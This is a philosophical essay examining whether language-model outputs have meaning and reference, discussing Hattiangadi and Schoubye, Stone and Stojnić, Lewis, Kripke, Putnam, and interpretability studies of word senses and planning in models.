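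### Meaning by pretence

If the outputs are meaningless, why does everyone seem to understand them? Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader named Sita can't help reading it, but she would readily agree that the ant hasn't said anything. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and they think we do the same with chatbots. On this account, the accusation that Riehl rejected was one he had himself read into ChatGPT's text.

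The pretence can be useful. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. You take "bat" to refer to the animal because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and you may well learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation from which you are likely to learn most, but they insist that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. This fits badly with their exception for "tall", since the question about mammals seems to settle the meaning of "bat" just as well as the father's question settled the comparison.

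The comparison with the ant is also misleading in one respect. The ant's trail looks meaningful only by coincidence, and questioning the ant further would yield nothing. People who treat a chatbot as a competent speaker repeatedly get relevant answers, which needs explaining. The usefulness of these answers doesn't by itself show that they have meaning. But the reader's pretence explains only why she reads the text as English, not why reading it that way works so well.

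### One word, two internal states

The argument from random sampling is the easiest to answer. Engineers can remove the randomness by making the program always choose the most probable token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably don't think this would make the outputs meaningful, so the randomness can't be the reason they lack meaning.

The point about the fish proves too much, because it also applies to human brains. Nerve cells carry sights, sounds and smells in similar electrical signals, and no single cell can detect which it is carrying, yet people can think about words. Speech also doesn't reach the ear already divided into words. Stone and Stojnić note that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", so listeners too have to work out where the units of meaning are.

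The claim that "bat" has a single vector would matter more if it were true of the whole network. Kaplan discusses someone who has two friends called John and mistakenly stores their names as one. Kaplan thinks that when this person says "John", there is no answer to which name he has uttered. If a model stored the words for both kinds of bat as one word throughout, it would be tempting to draw a similar conclusion about its use of "bat".

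But the claim holds only for a token's initial vector, before attention blends in its context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through the layers of three language models, using pairs of sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse". The internal states for the ambiguous word differed most between the two sentences in the middle layers. In the late layers these states became somewhat more alike, although the models' next-word predictions differed most there.

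Scott and colleagues tested whether the models used these differences by copying the internal state for an ambiguous word from one sentence into another. The models' predictions shifted towards ones that suited the sentence the state came from. So the models distinguish the two senses, and the distinction affects what they write next.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a network could distinguish two senses of "bat" without having a state about bats, because any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But so do the patterns of activity in Sita's brain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye take it for granted that her concept is about a mammal. Unless they explain what makes it so, they can't rule out that something similar could be true of a network.

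### Planning a word before writing it

The argument from training commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because predicting text well might require a model to work towards something beyond the next token. Researchers have looked for this in rhyming verse, where it helps to think of the rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added a line ending "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains that internal patterns called features were active for both "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the new line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

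Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict standard for planning. An internal state must cause the model both to produce a particular later word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, since researchers could do that for a model that always wrote the same thing.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". A model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, usually wrote "an" when it should have. When they switched off its features for the planned word, it got "an" wrong more often. Strengthening such features helped models that had failed.

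The evidence for longer plans is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning for rhymes in 23 open models, which anyone can download and inspect. But Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in verse. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui detected the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The others kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with.

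*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found even less evidence of planning. In experiments covering 8,640 lines of verse by open models, changing the internal state at the line break did not change the rhyme. The change strongly affected the next token, but its influence had disappeared six words later. The paper concludes that these models choose a rhyme only when they write it, though it acknowledges that its methods might miss some plans or that planning might appear only in larger models. The open models in all these studies are much smaller than the leading chatbots, so their failures are weak evidence about how those chatbots work.

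Some models trained to predict the next token evidently still represent a later word and write towards it, so we can't infer from the training task that only one intention is possible. But a plan to write "rabbit" may be about the word and not the animal. The accountant example comes closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because the model seems to settle on its answer before wording it, much as Sita thinks of the F train before she speaks. When Hanna and Ameisen used Spanish prompts, such as one whose answer was "el pulpo" (the octopus), the features they found responded to the answer's English equivalent. This suggests that the planned item can be more than a spelling, though the models did less well on the Spanish task.

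None of this is close to the intentions that Anne had towards her flatmate, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions of that kind. Post-training favours replies that human raters tend to like, and nothing guarantees that such replies will consistently convey any particular claim. A model might learn to begin with "Yes" whether or not the user's guess was right, because people like agreement. These doubts are reasonable, but they too rest largely on how developers trained the model.

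### The doctor who pointed at the wrong room

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever reject the third, since they now regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people.

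Stone and Stojnić's main example is a doctor who wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped at four, an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. The doctor intended neither the recipient nor the time, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. They conclude that words can mean something nobody had in mind. If meaning had to match the speaker's intention closely, the doctor's sentence would have meant nothing, and neither he nor the nurse would accept that.

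A defender of intentions can plausibly answer that the doctor had more than one intention. He wanted to talk about Mary, but he meant to do so by talking about the patient in the room he was pointing at. He also meant "in two hours" to run from the moment he spoke. If the more immediate intentions fix what the words refer to, "she" referred to Jane and "in two hours" meant seven o'clock. On this view, the words didn't mean what the doctor mainly wanted to convey, but their meaning still came from his intentions. Philosophers have developed this idea into a theory that ranks a speaker's intentions, though *Proximal intentions intentionalism* argues that the theory gives wrong results in some cases.

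Stone and Stojnić also imagine that the doctor accidentally texts the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for his child, who has a test at school. The nurse carries out a medical test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić again think that the nurse followed the doctor's instructions. But one could equally say that the message was about the school test and that the nurse made a blameless mistake. A hospital might excuse the nurse because the interpretation was reasonable, without deciding that it was correct.

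In both stories the doctor deliberately produced English words and meant something by them. The stories show that a sentence's meaning can differ from what its speaker chiefly had in mind, but they don't show that a sentence can have meaning when its producer has no intentions at all. Slips of the tongue are a harder test for the view that meaning needs intentions, because the speaker says a word he didn't intend to say. Kaplan thought such cases must be exotic, but Stone and Stojnić think they reveal how people ordinarily produce words.

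## Public language and the production of words

A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Stone and Stojnić note that she would lose the point, even if everyone could tell that she knew the answer. Her sentence is false, so it has a meaning, and it is about rats although she never intended to mention them. A natural explanation is that "rats" means rats in English, whatever she was thinking. On this view, a sentence has its meaning because it belongs to a public language.

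### Lewis on conventions

David Lewis thought that communities give words their meanings by convention, in much the way that Americans drive on the right by convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required six things of a convention, each of which must nearly always hold. For driving on the right, they are roughly these:

1. Everyone does it.
2. Everyone believes that the others do it.
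3. This belief gives everyone a good reason to do it too.
4. Everyone would rather that all drivers did it than that nearly all did.
5. A different practice, driving on the left, would have worked as well.
6. All this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Lewis treated a language in the abstract as a pairing of sentences with propositions, the things that can be true or false. English is one of countless possible pairings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that English is the language of a population if the population has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, meaning that speakers try to say only sentences that are true in English and hearers tend to believe them. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) adapts this into a definition for single sentences. On this definition, "It is raining" means that it is raining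 if people who say it ordinarily believe that it is raining, people who hear it ordinarily come to believe this, and expecting this to continue gives everyone a reason to keep doing it.

The word "ordinarily" allows for liars, actors and confused quiz contestants. Their sentences have the usual meaning because of what other people usually believe when they say the same sentences. So Lewis still derived meaning from minds, but from those of a whole population over time.

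Some critics think Lewis asked too much of speakers' minds. *Language Use Without Conventions* describes a case in which many French speakers come to believe that their language is entirely innate. They would then deny that it rests on a convention, so by Lewis's definition they would no longer be using French, which is absurd. This is a good objection to Lewis's sixth condition, which concerns what speakers know, but a weaker condition might avoid it.

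A chatbot that has no beliefs can't be truthful in Lewis's sense. Stone and Stojnić reply that the chatbot doesn't have to take part in the convention, as long as its designers have made it conform. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. But if a hailstone knocks a pawn forward one square, nobody has made a move. Lewis explains what the English sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means, but not why a particular string of letters on a screen is that sentence.

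### Ants, monkeys, parrots and people who recite

Waves can leave marks in the sand that look like the word "Spain". In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines Putnam's ant tracing "Nero played while Rome burned". A monkey at a typewriter might hit the keys for "Nice day today". Most people in this debate deny that the waves, the ant or the monkey has written any English.

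Herman Cappelen once argued against the view that one of two identical inscriptions can contain words while the other, produced by accident, contains none. This seemed odd to him, especially since anyone could use the accidental one to pass on a message. Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, answers that someone who holds up a page produced by a monkey can certainly mean that it is a nice day, but the page still contains no English. This seems right, because one could convey the same thing by holding up a pair of sunglasses.

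A parrot is a harder case because it learned "hello" from English speakers, so its sound has a connection to English that the marks in the sand lack. Stojnić still denies that parrots utter words. She says they copy sounds and lack a human mental lexicon, the store of words in long-term memory that people draw on when they speak. She disagrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that parrots and even recording devices produce words.

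People who recite by rote fall somewhere in between. A schoolboy who recites a Latin grace may know where each word begins and ends without knowing what any of them means. The singer who has learned her aria by ear is more like the parrot, and Stojnić holds that repeating sounds isn't enough to learn a word. Yet listeners who know the language hear meaningful words. One can reconcile these judgements by saying that the words are the librettist's and that the singer passes them on, as the photocopy passed on Carson's.

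Chatbots mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't be passing on whole sentences in this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even new text may inherit its meaning from the human text the model was trained on. Stone and Stojnić argue for the stronger claim that a model selects words much as a speaker does.

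### From a thought to a spoken word

The leading accounts of how people produce words come from the psychologists Willem Levelt and Gary Dell, and Stojnić bases her theory on what these accounts have in common. A speaker starts with a message that isn't yet in words. Part of the message is a concept, such as the concept of a dog. The concept activates an item in the mental lexicon that records what "dog" means and how it behaves grammatically. Some of the activation spreads to related items, such as "cat" and "bone". In the next step, called lexical selection, the most active item is chosen. The speaker's brain then works out the form of the word that the sentence needs, retrieves its sounds, puts them in order and plans the movements of the tongue and lips. Levelt thought that each stage finishes before the next begins, whereas Dell thought that they overlap, but Stojnić's argument doesn't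 depend on who is right.

Speakers make different slips at different stages of speech production. While forming the message, a speaker may focus on the wrong concept and think of a cat instead of a dog. During lexical selection, she may choose a related word instead of the right one and say "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". When her brain puts the sounds in order, it may swap them, so that "big feet" becomes "fig beet". Finally, she may plan everything correctly and still mangle the word as she pronounces it.

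Stojnić concludes that the item selected, not the speaker's intention, determines which word someone has uttered. The speaker who said "tennis bat" intended to say "racket", but "bat" was selected instead. Stojnić compares her to someone who reaches for a racket and picks up a bat by mistake, since wanting the racket doesn't turn the bat into one. Nothing in the accounts of speech production requires the speaker to have also had a hidden intention to say "bat", and she would deny having one.

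Two people can make the same sound but utter different words. Suppose each makes the sounds of "My grandmother lied" when she means that her grandmother died. If one of them selected "lied" by mistake, she uttered the word "lied". If the other selected "died" but got its first sound wrong, she uttered "died" and mispronounced it.

On Stojnić's view, even a grunt could count as an utterance of "dog" if the speaker had selected that word and then badly mispronounced it. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Ernie Lepore avoid this result by requiring an utterance to meet the local community's standards of pronunciation. Stojnić thinks they confuse which word someone uttered with how other people could tell. Many readers will find it hard to accept the grunt as a word, but the disagreement matters little for chatbots, which seldom misspell anything.

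Selection explains which of her own words a speaker has used. Stojnić adds that two speakers use the same word only if their items go back to the same coining through a chain of people learning from one another. "Dog" means dog in both English and the Australian language Mbabaram, but this is a coincidence, so they are two different words.

Slips show that a speaker can utter a word without intending to. Miller (2025), in *Words Without Intentions*, tries to show this without relying on mistakes. He imagines a thief disguised as a priest to rob a monastery, where priests and citizens speak different languages. The thief gets lost in a dark passage and sees somebody approaching, but can't tell whether it is a priest or a citizen. He utters a string of sounds that forms a single word in each language, asking for the library in one and the chapel in the other. Either answer would help him escape,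 so he intends neither word in particular. Miller thinks he still utters a word.

The thief's case may be awkward for Stojnić too, because it isn't obvious which item he selected. Both the thief and the quiz contestant also intended to speak and to say something. Their cases are good evidence that someone can produce a word without intending to use that very word, but they don't show that a system with no intentions could produce words. For that conclusion, Stone and Stojnić need selection alone to be enough to produce a word.

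### Two words spelled "racket"

Stone and Stojnić hold that a system's text has meaning only if the system selects its words by a suitable mechanism, those words have the right causal history, and the text is coherent in the way that conversation is.

English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment came through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for a noise probably began as an imitation of the sound. A child who knows only the first may be puzzled when somebody tells her to "cut the racket". She could take this as a strange order to cut up her sports equipment, or infer that there is another word that sounds the same. Stone and Stojnić think people build their mental lexicons through inferences of this kind, and that training leads a language model to a similar result more slowly.

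Early in training, the vectors that the model computes for "racket" in different sentences differ only slightly and at random. But the model is trained to predict the words nearby, which in some sentences are words like "tennis", "serve" and "fault", and in others words like "din", "awful" and "banging". Each adjustment that improves the predictions pushes the vectors for the first group of sentences one way and those for the second group another way. Eventually the vectors form two clusters, each of which leads to suitable predictions, even though the training text doesn't label "racket" as two different words.

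The causal history comes from the training text. People who had learned the two words from other people wrote its sentences about tennis and about noise. The clusters exist because of how these writers used the words, so Stone and Stojnić count the model's words as descending from the writers' words. The waves that formed "Spain" had no such connection to anyone's use of the word.

### Where the analogy is weakest

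A person's production of a word begins with a thought. When a speaker selects "dog", her concept of a dog triggers the selection, and the word itself is tied to that concept. A language model begins with the preceding text, and it distinguishes the two words spelled "racket" by the words that occur around them. Stone and Stojnić can say that this is enough to tell the two apart, since the meaning then comes from the community. But when a person says "racket", a thought about a racket explains why she produces the word at all, and Stone and Stojnić don't claim that a model has such thoughts.

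It is also unclear what counts as an item in a model's lexicon. The vectors for "racket" presumably vary between tennis and squash as well as between sport and noise, and the difference between two words and two shades of meaning of one word may be a matter of degree. Both of the studies that Stone and Stojnić cite for word senses in language models examined BERT, a model that fills gaps in text and doesn't write replies. The experiments by Scott and colleagues help somewhat by showing that the distinction between two senses of "mouse" affects what a model predicts next, but they also looked at words that the model was reading. When a chatbot writes "racket", the program draws the same token for either word, so any choice between the two words must happen in the network's earlier activity. The randomness of the draw is less of a problem, since a person who says the wrong word by mistake has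 still produced a word.

The most serious difficulty is that Stojnić's standard seems to have changed. In *Just Words* she excluded parrots because they lack a human mental lexicon and the human capacity for language. Language models lack both as well. In the later paper, she and Stone allow that very different mechanisms can select words, even a crude program that retrieves passages from a collection and joins them with simple paraphrases. This reasonably extends the theory beyond people, but makes it harder to say what the parrot is missing. The best answer is probably that a parrot repeats a whole phrase as one sound, whereas even the crude program chooses among words and fits them to the conversation.

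### How a conversation fixes "him" and "it"

The requirement that the text hang together is meant to settle what pronouns and other context-dependent words refer to. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" makes sense because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and can't find one. Stone and Stojnić argue that such connections also determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz's poke was a result of the tickling, but to Stanley if the sentence is listing two similar things that happened to him.

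Stone and Stojnić argue that these connections are more than clues to what the speaker intended. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People tend to hear this as a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners were simply looking for a sensible intention, they would take "her" to be Thatcher, a woman the sentence has just mentioned. Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule of English makes the pronoun refer to Reagan, who occupies the matching position in the first half of the sentence.

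This would explain how the "it" in ChatGPT's "it's a stunning piece" could refer to Guinzburg's essay, although none of ChatGPT's designers had heard of the essay. Guinzburg had just sent ChatGPT a link to the essay, which made it the most prominent thing the word could refer to.

Radulescu (2023), in *Intentionalism and the Natural Interpretation of Discourses*, argues that a theory based on speakers' intentions can explain examples of this sort too. The rules also don't settle whether "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" presents the poke as a result of the tickling. Stone and Stojnić treat the string as ambiguous between two underlying structures, each of which fixes who "him" is. Something must then determine which structure a given speaker produced. In a person, intention is an obvious candidate. For a chatbot, Stone and Stojnić would need to find the difference in the mechanism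 that produced the sentence, and they haven't shown where it lies.

New names are another test, because a name a chatbot has just made up can't have inherited a meaning from anyone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a real historical figure under an invented name. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. They took the name to refer to Robespierre and thought this was possible only if GPT-4 had intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić answer that a friend playing the same game might have Paul Barras in mind and get the history wrong. They think the friend's text would still be about Robespierre. This is less obvious than they suggest, since one could also say that the friend had said several false things about Barras.

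### Grindrod on joining a language that already exists

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of speech production. He distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs. He doubts that pre-training gives a language model inner states with content of their own. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that the model's words are meaningless, because people can rely on an existing language when they use words.

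He draws on a 2008 argument by the philosopher Emma Borg. Grice may have been right that linguistic conventions began with speakers' intentions. On this view, somebody first used a sign to mean something, others copied the practice, and it became established. But that doesn't show that everyone who later follows the convention needs the same sort of intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that an intention must fix the meaning on each occasion.

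Grindrod argues that language models qualify on two serious theories. The first comes from Gareth Evans. For Evans, each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with whoever or whatever bears the name. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information, while consumers only get it from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can all use it to talk about him. In Grindrod's view, language models are consumers of every name they use. They can supply much of the associated information and rephrase it on request. Even models without post-training are fairly good at inferring from "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" that Barbara is a person, the UK a place and the NHS an organisation.

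This partly supports the sceptics, since a language with no producers would lose its connection to the world. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a practice, mainly because many people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement. He suggests that the later conversation might settle which person a name referred to, an idea he takes from Eliot Michaelson.

Grindrod also uses Millikan's theory, on which a word's meaning depends on why people have kept reproducing it. For example, speakers and hearers go on using sentences that state facts because such sentences often give hearers true beliefs, and doing so is their function. A sentence keeps this function even when nobody believes it, and no mental state has to accompany it. The ant's trail is not part of this history of use, because the usefulness of the words had nothing to do with why the ant moved as it did. Grindrod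 thinks a language model's sentences do belong to it, because training makes the model sensitive to the purposes for which people have used each expression.

Grindrod denies that this is true of a simple program that always writes the word that most often follows the last one. Yet such a program writes "York" after "New" because people have found it useful to talk about New York. The language model's sensitivity is much greater, but it is hard to see why meaning should begin at one level of sensitivity and not another. He also groups parrots with the ant, but Millikan would not do so if Stojnić is right about her view.

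### A meaningful sentence without a speaker

Even if these arguments succeed, they establish only that a chatbot's words have expression meaning, which is all Stone and Stojnić set out to show. Critics may feel that expression meaning leaves out what matters most about language. When a friend says that your essay is stunning, you learn something about her opinion, and you can hold her to it. If ChatGPT writes the same sentence and it has only expression meaning, the sentence still means that the essay is stunning, but that may be nobody's opinion.

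Expression meaning is still enough for a reader to call a sentence false, notice that it contradicts an earlier one, and look for the source it cites. It would also explain how Riehl could find an accusation against Walters in ChatGPT's reply although nobody intended to accuse him. But it isn't enough to show that ChatGPT lied, since a lie requires a speaker who believes that what she says is false.

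Public language is much less help in explaining what outputs mean when they aren't sentences. By convention, the numeral "550" stands for a number, but no convention of English or arithmetic makes it a measure of creditworthiness or connects it to Lucie. The bank could print "credit score" beside it, but so could the programmer who made SkinVision print a verdict of murder. The words would have their ordinary meaning in both cases, and we would still need to explain what the number had to do with anyone's credit.

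## Chains of use that connect words to things

Philosophers have studied the connection between words and things most closely for names. An older theory held that a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke developed influential criticisms of this theory in the 1960s and 1970s (Pepp, 2025, *Reference without intentions in large language models*).

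*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) gives the example of Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The article is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved it. His message is a false claim about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. So Luke can refer to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is wrong.

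A defender of the older theory could look for a belief of Luke's that is more likely to be true, such as that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting a point of Kripke's, reply that even this could be false. Everyone at the time might have known both men as "Georg Kreisel", with historians renaming them later, and Luke would still be talking about Peano.

In Kripke's alternative, a name starts with a baptism, in which somebody gives it to a person or thing, as Peano's parents did. This is a case of anchoring, the event or process that first ties a word to a thing. Other people learn the name from those who were there and pass it on. The chain runs through Peano's relatives, his colleagues and the writers of textbooks to the careless author of the article, and then to Luke. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because this chain leads back to the baptism,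 whatever Luke believes. Mandelkern and Linzen call this account an idealisation, since many words have no single moment of origin.

### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like Earth but has a different chemical, XYZ, in its rivers instead of H2O. Its inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called water. Yet a visitor from Earth could truly say that there was no water on Twin Earth. The visitor's word refers to H2O because that is the liquid people on Earth had been using the word for.

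Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "water" already meant H2O before chemists discovered its composition, because the chemists found out what water was rather than giving the word a new meaning.

Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches even though she can't distinguish them from elms. Part of the explanation is again the history of the word. Putnam added that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whichever trees experts use it for, a practice philosophers call deference.

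### The model that read Luke's article

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to a common argument against language models. The argument is that a model trained only on text has access only to form, the arrangement of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols determines what the symbols refer to. They reply that the training text is more than form, because people wrote it while talking about things. Suppose developers train a model on the article that Luke read, and the model then writes "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The argument goes like this:

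1. The author of the article used "Peano" to refer to Peano, although what the author said about him was false.
2. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and the same is true of the model.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano all the same, because it goes back to him through the article.
4. The model's word also goes back to Peano through the article.
5. So if the model's connection to the article is of the right kind, its word refers to Peano too.

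Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the connection is of the right kind. As evidence that it is, they say that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways, so they look more like members of our speech community than like ants leaving trails in sand. This is weak evidence, since sceptics already agree that chatbots look like speakers.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that Izzy has referred to Peano. His case is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system must see or touch things before its words can refer to anything. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so readers will also credit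 him with intentions, and his case doesn't show that words can refer without them.

### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke thought that, at each link of the chain, the person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of "Napoleon" has a history that goes back to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark.

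Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they argue that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use the word as others do. She doesn't have to think about her speech community. Nor can the intention be to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke intends to name the person who proved the theorem and names Peano instead. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have the implicit intention. Perhaps that takes consciousness or goals of one's own, but they warn against setting a standard for models that children wouldn't meet.

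Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models can't meet even this standard, for the reasons they give against implicit intentions in general. In their account of implicit deference, someone in Luke's position who reads about Peano acquires a concept of him, and this concept later leads her to say "Peano". If she then named a pet aardvark "Peano", she would have to form a separate concept, which would explain her use of the name for the aardvark.

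On this account, the intention serves to separate people who keep using an old name from people who start using a new one that sounds the same. A chatbot can draw a similar distinction. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon likes to eat, a competent chatbot will suggest ants and termites. In another conversation, it will describe the emperor's campaigns. The experiments on the two senses of "mouse" point to internal differences of this kind. This doesn't prove that a chatbot defers to anyone, but on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, implicit deference doesn't require much more.

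They raise another problem with names that many people share. If most of the training text that contains "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, they say, the name might refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This assumes that a model has a single vector for the name, which, as with "bat", is true only before the model takes in the surrounding text. The problem is more serious for two obscure people with the same name, whom a model may confuse, like Kaplan's man with two friends called John. There may then be no fact about which of them the name refers to.

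Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that models inherit the reference of names because their training sustains it. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. In reply, Koch holds that a model doesn't need an intention to preserve reference, because its design keeps its use of a name continuous with past use. This is a plausible answer to the aardvark example. People need the intention because they can give an old name to a new pet. During pre-training, a model that used "Napoleon" very differently from the people who wrote the text would make bad predictions, and the training would correct it.

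Pepp also defends reference without intentions, but she thinks human speech and model text get their meaning differently. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she contrasts the view that meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words with the view that it comes from the language itself, whatever its users believe or intend. She thinks speech gets meaning from both sources and a model's text only from the language. In her view, people who call the model's meaning an illusion have noticed only the source that models lack.

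This would explain why both sides of the dispute have convincing examples. Sita's intention seemed to settle which kind of bat she meant, while the quiz contestant's sentence was about rats despite her intention. Pepp still needs to say which source takes priority when the two conflict in a person, but they can't conflict in a model that has only one of them. A view like hers also doesn't require accepting Kripke's account of human names. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, counts her among a group of philosophers, influenced by Donnellan, who reject it.

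### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), objects that even in people, a word's history doesn't generally explain its reference. His argument relies on a theory of explanation called contrastivism. According to this theory, asking why something happened always means asking why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis can get the disease paresis, and only about one in ten of them does. If John has paresis, his untreated syphilis explains why he has it and José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, don't. It doesn't explain why John has paresis and another man with untreated syphilis doesn't.

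Ostertag grants that history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth used the word around H2O and never around XYZ. But history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so people who used the word around H2O also used it around oxygen.

Deferring to chemists doesn't settle what "water" refers to, because chemists use the word in more than one way. They could insist on using it only for pure H2O, but they also ask for a glass of water from the tap. Even in the laboratory, what counts as water depends on the task. A chemist who needs a warm bath to hold a reaction at a steady temperature will accept water that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of the same atoms. Someone has to determine which of these uses the rest of us defer to. Ostertag doubts that a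 theory can explain this by appealing only to history and leaving out what speakers believe and can distinguish.

This is a strong objection to the claim that history alone explains reference. It is weaker against the claim that models can borrow reference, because it mainly concerns how a word first gets tied to one thing. Peano's left hand was present at his baptism too, yet Luke's "Peano" refers to the whole man. Luke didn't have to rule out the hand, because earlier speakers already used the name for the man and Luke took it over from them. If a model can take over words as Luke does, it doesn't have to rule out oxygen either.

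Kripke's aardvark example raises the question of whether a model can take over the references of human words, and Ostertag arrives at the same question. He accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist picture for people as well as for models. They first point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but it is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to. Words like "here" raise a different problem, since a language model doesn't have a location the way a speaker does. They are right that chains of use can't explain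 the meaning of every word. But this is just as true of human speech, and it doesn't show that a model's "Peano" fails to refer.

They also object, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that the tokens a model processes often aren't words. This objection seems less important because, as Lederman and Mahowald observe, a photocopier responds only to ink and still produces copies of words.

Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, which becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider it fairly obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this model's "Peano" would refer to nobody. Their theory implies this, because no one in the model's history was ever talking about Peano.

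More basically, Baggio and Murphy claim that people, not words, refer to things. A reader sees the same shapes in Luke's message and the ants' trail, and for all she knows, a virus on her phone produced the message. They conclude that the difference lies in the reader's mind, because she assumes that Luke meant something. But a difference can be real even if nobody can detect it by looking, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from.

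Baggio and Murphy have a better argument, based on a view called meta-internalism. On this view, the outside world may help determine what a word refers to, but the speaker's mind determines whether it does. For example, what "water" refers to might depend on chemistry for someone who uses the word for a single underlying substance, but not for someone who uses it for any clear, drinkable liquid. If this is right, a model can't simply inherit a word's reference. Something inside the model must make the word's reference depend on history, and they think models lack the necessary mental structures. An externalist could reply that the minds of the people who wrote the training text are enough, but would need to argue for that.

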